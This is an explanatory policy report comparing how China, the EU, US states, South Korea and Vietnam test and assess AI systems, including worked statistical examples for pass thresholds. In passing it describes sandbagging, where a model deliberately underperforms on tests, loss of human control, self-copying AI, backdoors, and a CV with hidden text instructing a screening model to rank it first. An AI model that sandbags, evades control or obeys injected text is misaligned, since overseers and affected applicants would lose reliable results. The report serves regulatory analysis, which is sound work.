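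Beijing's internet office had cut the average filing time to two months by February 2026 by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is still a long time for a company that releases several models a year. Officials may also be using the guidance to help providers fix problems before they file, which would reduce the number of visible rejections.

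In 2026 the police inspected models and services that had already completed filing or registration, and the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published its conclusions on 6 December. It found that most operators still concentrated their resources on getting models to produce fewer wrong statements and lacked verifiable control over outputs and over how data moved and was used. The bureau wrote that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe.

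### Duties after launch

After launch, the provider must continuously monitor user input for attacks, such as attempts to steal data or override the model's instructions. It must evaluate the model regularly and have emergency measures ready. It must deal promptly with any safety problem it finds and adjust the model, for instance through further fine-tuning. An inspector can ask for the monitoring logs and the records of how the provider handled each problem.

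The provider must repeat its safety assessment after an important update. The standard does not define "important", and the provider can do the assessment in-house, so a company that changes its model every few weeks has considerable freedom to decide which versions need a new test. However, inspectors following the appendix look for an assessment record after each important update, so a company would need to be able to explain a missing one.

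The provider must detect illegal or unhealthy requests and announce a rule for suspending users who keep making them. The 2024 document set the threshold at three such requests in a row or five in one day. The 2025 standard requires a daily limit but lets each provider choose the number. A higher limit makes users who trigger a keyword by accident less likely to be suspended, but it also gives people more attempts to get around the safeguards.

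The provider must also employ monitoring staff in numbers "appropriate to the scale of the service", but there is no set ratio of staff to users. These employees follow changes in national policy and analyse complaints, and the provider must keep records showing that their work improved the service. It must also give the public a way to complain and set time limits for handling complaints.

Live apps must display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, and separate rules require labels on AI-generated content. If a company trains on what users type, it must let them opt out, normally within four clicks of the main screen.

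A model that runs on a phone is harder to supervise because it can work without a connection. The standard requires a safety module on the device that checks outputs against keywords and keeps logs. When the phone is online, the provider must update the keywords and security settings. According to the law firm Merits & Tree, three of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 ran on phones, and one of the 133 was a human-like chatbot, a type that has had its own rules since July 2026.

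### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The 2025 standard keeps many numbers from the earlier document, which TC260 published in February 2024. These include the 31 risks, the 2,000 questions, the samples of 1,000 and 300, and the marks for outputs and refusals. Under the 2024 document, a model had to reach 90 per cent in each of three checks, which used human assessors, keywords and a classification model (software that sorts answers into categories). The 2025 standard combines the keyword and classification checks into one technical check.

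The later version also gives more detail on training data and adds a requirement to check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. But it drops several requirements from 2024. Back then, a provider that built on another company's foundation model had to choose one that had been filed, and it had to assess the supply chain for its chips and software. It also could not train on information that China's cybersecurity laws block.

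The 2024 document told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for malware or for biological and chemical weapons, but it gave no test or pass mark for any of these severe risks. The 2025 standard does not name them, although a sampled answer that helped someone build a weapon could still count as a danger to national security or health.

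TC260's later *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself and lists preventing loss of control among its principles. But the framework is guidance and does not add these dangers to the standard's scored test.

### Arguments for and against the score

The test's main weakness is that the provider writes the questions. It knows which ones its model handles badly and can write fewer of them, especially among the 870 whose subjects it chooses. The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. Nothing requires them to keep that bank separate from the one used for the assessment.

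Each provider controls its own question bank, so scores from different companies are not comparable. An inspector can rerun one company's test, but if two companies each report 93 per cent, their results do not show which model is safer. A common question bank that officials kept secret and changed regularly would solve much of this problem, although someone would still have to choose the questions.

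Another objection is that the list of risks mixes political censorship with safety. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In its introduction to the 2024 document, CSET pointed out that other countries also recognise some of the listed risks, such as bias and disclosure of personal data, while the rules on Chinese politics and history are particular to a heavily censored internet. The qualified rate counts an answer that criticises the state and one that encourages terrorism as one failure each, so a developer could raise its score by suppressing more political speech without making the model any less dangerous. Publishing a separate result for each risk would let readers distinguish censorship from improvements in safety.

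CSET doubts whether the authorities can enforce the standard's more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. The police findings support this doubt, at least for the duties that depend on records and internal controls. The bureau describes companies that buy security equipment they never use and announce management rules they do not follow. It warned that if a company cannot prove it applied a rule, inspectors may treat this as evidence of poor management.

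A numerical test has advantages over a duty to act reasonably. A small company can find out how many questions to prepare, how many to sample and what result to aim for. Shanghai's testing platform is meant to make such assessments affordable for smaller firms, which would be much harder if law firms disagreed about what counts as an adequate test. A pass mark also gives officials a specific result to dispute, which California's SB 53 does not.

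The limit on wrong refusals is a sound idea that does not depend on China's political rules. Safety tests that count only harmful answers give high scores to models that refuse too much, and users of those models may be unable to get answers about an illness or a historical event. Another country could replace the 31 risks with its own list and keep the limit.

A passing score is moderate evidence that the model usually avoids obvious violations involving the listed content when the provider uses its own questions to elicit them. The evidence is stronger if an independent assessor repeats the test with new questions. A pass is very weak evidence about whether the model could help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control, because the standard does not require testing for those abilities.

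## The European conformity assessment for high-risk systems

China's standard sets national pass marks for a model's output. The EU makes each provider of a high-risk system choose its own limits, test against them and declare that the product complies. The AI Act calls this procedure conformity assessment. The software firm in the earlier example will have to complete it for any new CV-screening tool it launches on or after 2 December 2027.

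### Deciding whether the tool is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive purposes in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, such as the CV-screening tool.

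A provider can still claim that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But the exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. A tool that ranks applicants by their likely job performance does this, so it remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

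A firm that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, removed the summary of that reasoning from the registration form. The public will therefore see which exemption a firm claims but not its reasons. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

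AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows a separate route. A system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The July amendments narrowed this category by excluding components used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

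### Fixing the limits before the test

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to estimate them under normal use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must remove these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those that remain, and give deployers the information and training they need. Suppose the CV-screening tool gives low scores to older applicants because it has learned to score recent graduates higher. The firm could remove graduation dates from the input, have a recruiter check a share of the rejections, and warn the supermarket chain about the problem.

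The firm must also test the tool before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has already defined. A metric is a quantity to measure, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects, and a threshold is a limit on that quantity. The Act doesn't define "probabilistic". The phrase may mean a limit on an error rate, since no screening tool is right every time. On a stricter reading, the firm must show with a stated level of confidence that the true error rate is below the limit, because a tool can do well in a small test by luck.

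Here is what the firm might write down under the stricter reading, with invented figures. It assembles applications from 3,000 people whom a panel of recruiters, after careful review, judged to be qualified. Before running the tool, it sets two limits:

- The tool may wrongly reject at most 5 per cent of qualified applicants overall, because individual recruiters working at normal speed wrongly rejected 6 per cent of the same people.
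- It may wrongly reject at most 7 per cent in any group, because some variation is hard to avoid but no group should do much worse than it would with a human recruiter.

The firm also decides that it needs 95 per cent confidence that each limit holds. It can estimate the highest plausible error rate with a standard approximation:

upper estimate ≈ p + 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the error rate in the test and n is the number of people tested. The tool passes if the upper estimate is below the limit.

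| Group | Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected | Error rate | Upper estimate | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,000 | 120 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5% | Pass |
| Women | 1,400 | 64 | 4.6% | 5.5% | 7% | Pass |
| Men | 1,600 | 56 | 3.5% | 4.3% | 7% | Pass |
| Over 50 | 300 | 18 | 6.0% | 8.3% | 7% | Fail |

The tool fails the test for applicants over 50, although its measured error rate for them is 6 per cent and the limit is 7. Only 300 people in that group were tested, so the true rate could easily be above the limit. The firm can improve the tool or test more people. If the measured rate stayed at 6 per cent, the firm would need to test about 1,500 applicants over 50 to show that the true rate is within the limit.

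These two limits would not be enough on their own, because a tool that accepted everybody would never reject a qualified applicant. The firm also needs a limit on how many unqualified people the tool accepts. The test also depends on the panel's judgement. If the recruiters undervalued older applicants, they would have labelled many of the people the tool wrongly rejects as unqualified, and the test would not count those rejections as errors.

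Since the law sets no number, another firm could allow 15 per cent, or choose a different metric that makes its product look better. An authority could object that the limit is not "appropriate to the intended purpose", but it would have no official figure to compare the limit with. It would also have trouble establishing whether the firm set the limit before the test. The technical documentation must contain dated and signed test reports and explain why the metrics are suitable, but the firm does not have to send its limits to anyone beforehand.

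### Data, accuracy and quality management

Article 10 requires the data used to train and test the tool to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where customers will use the tool. Applications for office jobs in the Netherlands, for example, would be poor training data for a tool that ranks shop workers in Portugal. A provider that trains and tests its tool on data from the intended setting is presumed to meet this last requirement, according to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act.

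The firm must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. This requires knowing which applicants belong to which group. Age and sex are ordinary personal data, but ethnic origin, religion and health are among the "special categories" that have stricter protection under EU data protection law. The new Article 4a lets the firm use such data to find and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The firm may not give other parties access to the data and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. These limits protect applicants but make it harder for an outside researcher to repeat the firm's test.

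Article 15 requires the tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but again sets no minimum. The firm must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, how well the tool performs for particular groups. The supermarket chain could then see the 6 per cent error rate for applicants over 50 before buying. The tool must also resist manipulation, such as hidden text in a CV that instructs the model to rank it first. If the tool keeps learning after release, the firm must guard against feedback loops, in which the tool's own past rankings become training data and reinforce its mistakes.

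Article 17 covers the company more than the product. It requires the firm to have a quality management system, with written procedures for areas including design, testing, data handling, record-keeping and incident reporting. The system must specify how often staff carry out tests and which managers are responsible. A small firm may do this on a smaller scale, as long as the level of protection stays the same.

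The firm may not know much about the general-purpose model inside its tool, so Article 25 requires the firm and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. The article exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components, but not suppliers of open-source general-purpose models. The July amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the Act leaves the two companies to negotiate what is "necessary", and a three-person firm has little bargaining power against a large developer.

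### When a provider may assess itself

For the CV-screening tool, the firm does the conformity assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical documentation shows the tool meets the requirements, and that the development process and the plan for monitoring after release match that documentation. Nobody outside the firm has to see the tool, the data or the test results before sale.

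Other systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed purposes other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
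| Biometric system for which these do not exist, or whose provider follows them only in part | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

If a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, a market surveillance authority (a public body that checks products on sale) carries it out instead of a notified body.

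A notified body's assessment is much stronger evidence than a provider's own. The notified body can get full access to the training and test data and demand further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate ones itself. When all other reasonable means have failed, it can get access to the trained model, including its parameters. It can refuse a certificate, and if the problem lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A certificate lasts at most four years for systems on the Annex III list and five for AI in products. But the provider chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the body a commercial reason to be accommodating.

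Oddly, a tool that can decide whether thousands of people get an interview needs no outside check, while a system for recognising emotions may need one. The Act lets the Commission require assessment by notified bodies for the other seven areas too. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

### From declaration to sale

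Once the tool passes, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, which names the tool, lists the standards used and states that the firm issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility". The firm must keep the declaration and the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the tool goes on the market. It then adds the CE marking, the symbol that also appears on toys and electrical goods sold in the EU. For software, this can be a digital mark in the interface.

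Finally, the firm registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The entry includes the tool's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is on sale, the declaration and the instructions for use. The instructions must state accuracy levels, so a rejected applicant who knows which tool the employer used could look up those levels. The firm keeps the test reports and the reasons for the limits in its own files.

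The firm can then start selling the tool. It needs a new assessment only if it substantially modifies the tool, meaning it makes a change that was not planned in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the tool continues to learn, changes that the firm specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A firm that properly documents monthly retraining in advance can therefore update the tool every month without a new assessment.

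### Which standards are finished

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into engineering practice. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the law, has it cited in the Official Journal. The presumption of compliance begins only after this citation and applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

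The first standard to be adopted was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Two catalogue pages from iTeh Standards, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*, show the progress of drafts on risk management and cybersecurity.

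| Standard | Subject | Main article | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Finished, in effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft, publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft, publication planned for 30 March 2027 |

The quality management standard EN 18286 gives providers a way to organise their work and a presumption that they comply with Article 17. Following it does not show that a CV-screening tool treats applicants fairly, because a well-organised company can still build an inaccurate product. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything".

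The risk management standard matters more for the tool itself, but it will not provide the missing number either. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. An inspector could therefore fault a firm for having no criteria, but would find it harder to challenge lax ones.

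The dates for the two drafts could slip again. In Germany, the public could comment on the risk management draft until 11 November 2026, less than five months before its planned publication, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that they could skip the final formal vote on a draft that does well in the comment stage. Comments would then go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A standard could therefore gain legal effect before known objections are answered. The Commission's review is a safeguard, and it took about three months for EN 18286. At the same pace, the risk management standard would take effect around July 2027, five months before the duties begin.

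The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. Reading the German and English draft on risk management costs at least €173.40. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the work is.

### Why the duties moved to 2027 and 2028

The Commission's original target for the standards was 30 April 2025, but the law firm Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) already predicted a delay. The newsletter adamleonsmith later reported that a target of August 2025 had slipped to 2026. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that the Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and that several countries had not yet named their enforcement bodies. By June, the Commission had released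 a draft of the guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication, describes the Commission's November 2025 proposal to start the high-risk duties only when standards and other support were available. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which postpone the duties by sixteen months for the Annex III list and by a year for AI in products. Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent standards bodies from delaying the law by working slowly, but the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline, so cautious firms had probably already paid for much of the preparation.

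The European Parliament and Council argued that keeping the original date, without standards and authorities in place, would significantly raise the cost of complying. The argument is strongest for systems that may need an outside assessment. Without harmonised standards or specifications from the Commission, a provider of biometric systems cannot assess its own systems and must find a notified body, of which there may be few. For medical devices and similar products, the July law lets existing notified bodies assess the AI requirements as well, but those bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Small companies also have a good argument, since large competitors can more easily afford lawyers to work out what "appropriate" means.

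The argument is weaker for self-assessed systems such as the CV-screening tool. Standards are voluntary, and Article 9 already requires firms to find the risks, choose metrics, set limits, test and keep records. A firm can measure how often its tool wrongly rejects women or older people without a European standard, and the coming standard will let the firm set its own limit anyway. The Commission could also have written its own "common specifications", which Article 41 allows when standards are late and which give the same presumption of compliance.

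The delay also reduces protection for longer than sixteen months, because systems already on the market are exempt. A tool launched during the extra time and left unchanged can stay in use for years without the assessment. Job applicants keep their rights under equality and data protection law, but an applicant who suspects discrimination will have no technical documentation or declared error rates to cite.

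On balance, the postponement was reasonable for biometrics and products because they depend on outside bodies that were not ready. For self-assessed systems, legislators could have kept the original date for the duties to test and record results, and delayed only the formal declaration and marking.

### South Korea, Vietnam and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. A company must check whether its system is "high-impact", a category that includes hiring and loan decisions, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it is, the company needs a risk management plan, human oversight, measures to protect users, a way to explain results as far as technically possible, and records of these steps. It only has to try to assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights. The law requires no outside approval before sale, and the maximum fine is 30 million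 won, roughly $20,000. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, is closer to the EU model. Providers classify their systems as high, medium or low risk, and high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use. An outside body must certify the high-risk systems that the prime minister lists, while providers of the others may do their own assessments. Vietnam is stricter than the EU about systems already in use, which have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. The EU exempts most such systems until they change.

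Colorado has moved away from requiring assessments. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. Developers will have to give deployers documentation about a tool's intended uses and limitations. Employers will have to tell applicants when an automated tool plays a material part in a decision, explain rejections, and let applicants correct wrong data and ask for human review.

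None of the three laws sets a maximum error rate. Unlike the EU's conformity assessment, Colorado's approach gives a rejected applicant a direct way to challenge the result, although the AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. But an applicant sees only one decision, so only a test that compares results across groups would reveal that a tool rejects older people slightly too often. Article 9 should prompt providers to run such a test.

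## Risk evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to look for dangerous abilities in the model itself, because the same model can edit a letter for one user and help another plan a cyberattack. The maker of a hiring tool, by contrast, can test for the ways it is likely to fail at its one main purpose. Under Article 55, as published by the Future of Life Institute, providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

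The article does not specify how to run an evaluation or which results would be too dangerous. The method is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code expressly provides that following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Choosing the risks and setting the levels

Every signatory with such a model must examine four risks:

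- **Weapons:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes large, sophisticated attacks easier or more damaging.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

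The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One scenario might describe a criminal group with little technical skill that uses the model to break into hospital networks.

Next, the developer divides each of the four risks into tiers. Each tier is a level of ability, such as attacking a company network without human help. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can currently do, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier must define a higher one. Developers must also describe the safeguards that each tier requires and estimate when their models will reach the next tier.

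The developer must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves later or users get around the safeguards. The Code does not specify the size of this margin.

The company puts all this into its safety framework, which it must approve at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The company reviews the framework at least once a year.

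### Testing what the model can do

Developers can use sets of questions, simulated tasks, adversarial testing or "human uplift studies", which compare people with and without the model's help. They must include some open-ended testing, because a fixed list of questions is unlikely to reveal unexpected abilities.

A model can do poorly on a test because it lacks the ability or because the test failed to bring it out. The Code therefore requires state-of-the-art *elicitation*, which means trying to draw out the model's full ability. Testers must at least match the skill and resources of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the tools that customers will have. If customers can let the model run software and browse the web, a test in a plain chat window is not enough. Testers must also reduce the risk of *sandbagging*, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly.

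The number of attempts matters too. Suppose that a developer sets a tier at taking over a simulated company network in 10 per cent of attempts (the figure is invented). The team runs the test 20 times and the model fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is

P(no successes) = (1 − p)^n

A model whose true success rate is exactly at the 10 per cent limit would still fail all 20 attempts about 12 per cent of the time. The team would need 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If it set the limit at 5 per cent to add a safety margin, it would need 59.

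An attacker can also keep trying. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 5 per cent of them has a 23 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 64 per cent chance in twenty. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail every time, so these figures can overstate the benefit of repetition. Some developers already report success over repeated attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

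Under the Code, testers also need enough computing power, relevant expertise and, for most risks, at least 20 business days. Where appropriate, they get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because the model might otherwise refuse a dangerous task that it could perform, and the testers would underestimate its ability. If the release decision depends on the safeguards, the testers must test those separately, including against people who try to defeat them.

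### When outsiders must take part

Signatories must also have outside evaluators test the model, and these evaluators may not depend on the developer financially or operationally. This is stricter than the rule for notified bodies, which the provider chooses and pays. It is unclear whether a firm that earns most of its income from one developer would count as independent.

There are two exceptions. The first applies when a developer searches early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and it must have no known differences that would make it materially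 more dangerous.

A weakness of the second exception is that a developer can skip outside testing by comparing its new model with one that never went through the Code's assessment. The earlier model may have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, as long as the developer understands it well and has no reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. This should matter little for the most capable new models, since they outperform their predecessors, but it could exempt many smaller ones.

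Outside testing was the most disputed measure during the drafting, according to a position statement by interface, a European think tank that supports such testing. Companies objected that the measure went beyond the AI Act, which allows internal evaluations. According to CSIS, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

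The companies are right about the Act's wording. But an outside team has less reason than a company's own team to stop testing once the results look reassuring, and there is an exception for companies that look for outside evaluators and can't find any, which deals with the shortage of evaluators.

### From test results to release

The developer compares the results with its risk tiers. It must find the risk acceptable before it develops the model further, uses it internally or releases it. If the risk is too high, the developer must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code therefore bans the release of dangerous models, as judged by criteria the developer writes.

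A developer may still be able to release a model that reaches a tier. If the model in the example took over the network in 6 of 29 attempts, the developer could offer it only to vetted customers, block suspicious requests and argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

The company makes that argument in a Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must send a shorter one without delay. The AI Office does not have to approve either report before the release.

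The full report describes the tests, results and safeguards, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold, and the developer must update the report if any of them occurs.

For each relevant evaluation, the developer must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let officials see whether the model failed a task or the testing software crashed. Five samples can miss a software fault, though. If a fault spoiled 20 per cent of the attempts, five random samples would include a spoiled attempt about 67 per cent of the time. If it spoiled 5 per cent, the chance would be only about 23 per cent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should probably do so whenever a low score is the main reason for calling a model safe.

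The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summary of the framework and the report only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

### Testing again after changes

A developer must update its report whenever it has reason to think that the report's justification no longer holds. More training, new tools or extra computing power for each answer can all invalidate the justification. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment before the changed model reaches the market. For each of its most capable models, it also sends the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities are unchanged or a more capable replacement is less than a month away.

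Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. These can catch a dangerous ability before the model is finished. The developer decides whether a change is "material", so a company that releases many small updates could test too rarely. Chinese providers could do the same, because they decide which changes are "important".

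### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

The safety chapter may currently affect only a minority of the signatories. Its chairs drafted it assuming that about 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk, according to their statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the Act's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and asked the Commission to update it. They also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

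The Commission expects to send more frequent and more detailed information requests to companies that refuse to sign, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). This gives companies that already test their models thoroughly a good reason to sign, though those that object to outside evaluators may prefer to answer the extra requests.

### Anthropic's decision on Mythos

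According to CSIS, Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. Because of this dangerous ability, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release the model publicly and gave access only to a limited set of vetted organisations.

This ability would fall under the Code's cyber offence risk, and one of the Code's suggested safeguards is limiting access to vetted users. Restricted access made sense because Mythos can find flaws for criminals to exploit as well as for software companies to repair.

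The number of vulnerabilities does not measure how much damage the model could cause. Some flaws are harmless in practice, and an attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working attack and get past other defences. A developer deciding whether to release the model would also want to know how well it performs these later steps and how much it helps someone with little skill.

CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic's decision and that another company might have released the model. That criticism was fair in April, but since August the AI Office has been able to restrict or recall a model in the EU once it identifies a breach or a serious systemic risk. If only the developer has tested the model, the AI Office would probably depend heavily on the developer's own results to identify either one.

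### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from models used inside the company. The law requires testing only to the extent that the developer commits to it in the framework.

One developer could therefore promise a short expert review and another months of experiments, and both could comply. Neither may exaggerate what it did, because false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are banned, but the ban does not require a more thorough assessment.

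California's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than the Code's list. In the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal used a model to find a flaw and then directed the attack personally, the Code would count the model's help as part of the cyber offence risk, but California's definition might not, even if the attack caused more than $1 billion of damage.

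New York's RAISE Act largely copies California's approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's briefing, calls the two laws' framework and report requirements identical and says enforcement begins in January 2027. But the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is slightly stricter, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. A framework that promised only "appropriate testing" would be easier to challenge in New York.

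New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can demand further reports. A large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but the company does not have to pass a safety test. Violations, which include failing to follow the company's own framework, carry a maximum penalty of $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Before the amendment, the maximums were ten times as high.

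An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from releasing high-risk models, but legislators removed that ban. Neither state's law requires a developer to withhold a dangerous model unless the developer's own framework does.

New York, like California, leaves outside evaluation optional. Illinois requires it, and evaluators there must report breaches and can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that these rules could discourage independent researchers, who often do such evaluations. A separate New York State Senate bill would require an outside verifier to check every year whether a developer had followed its framework and made only permitted redactions. This check would expose violations of the framework, but a developer whose framework required very little could still pass.

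A developer can meet most of these requirements with one set of documents. The evaluation organisation METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical company, draws mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53. California and New York also accept a system card, the technical report that developers often publish with a new model, if it contains the required information.

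### South Korea's duty for very large models

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a separate safety duty for what Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls "high-performance" AI. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the duty covers only systems that exceed a compute threshold, use cutting-edge technology, and are risky enough to significantly affect people's safety and fundamental rights.

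The company must manage risks throughout the system's life. A draft notice from the science ministry covers identifying, assessing and reducing risks, handling incidents and submitting the results, as summarised in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Unlike California, South Korea therefore makes the assessment itself a legal duty. The ministry can inspect companies and order them to correct or suspend a service, which threatens a large developer more than the law's small fines do.

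According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), South Korea was the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier AI. This is true only among countries, because the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's had started three weeks before South Korea's.

| Law or code | Is testing compulsory? | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
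| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | Documentation for the AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, usually with outside evaluators as well | Full report to the AI Office, public summary where necessary |
| California SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Public framework and summary of results |
| New York RAISE Act | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Public framework, summary of results and ownership statement |
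| South Korea AI Basic Act | Risk assessment is compulsory | Results for the science ministry |

### Four measures in common

CSIS compared six American state laws and bills, the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments that AI companies made in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. It found four measures in all nine texts: developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models, and take steps to reduce those risks.

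CSIS's sample contains no Asian law, and several of the texts are voluntary or never became law, so CSIS goes too far in calling the four measures an emerging global baseline. CSIS also explains that the same companies, researchers and campaign groups helped shape many of the texts. The agreement among the texts therefore shows what these groups could accept, but is weaker evidence that the measures work.

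The texts differ more on the measures that would restrict developers most. Some require developers to use outside evaluators, while others make this optional. CSIS found no consensus on whether to make developers withhold a model that is too dangerous. None of the newer state bills include the emergency shutdown that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required.

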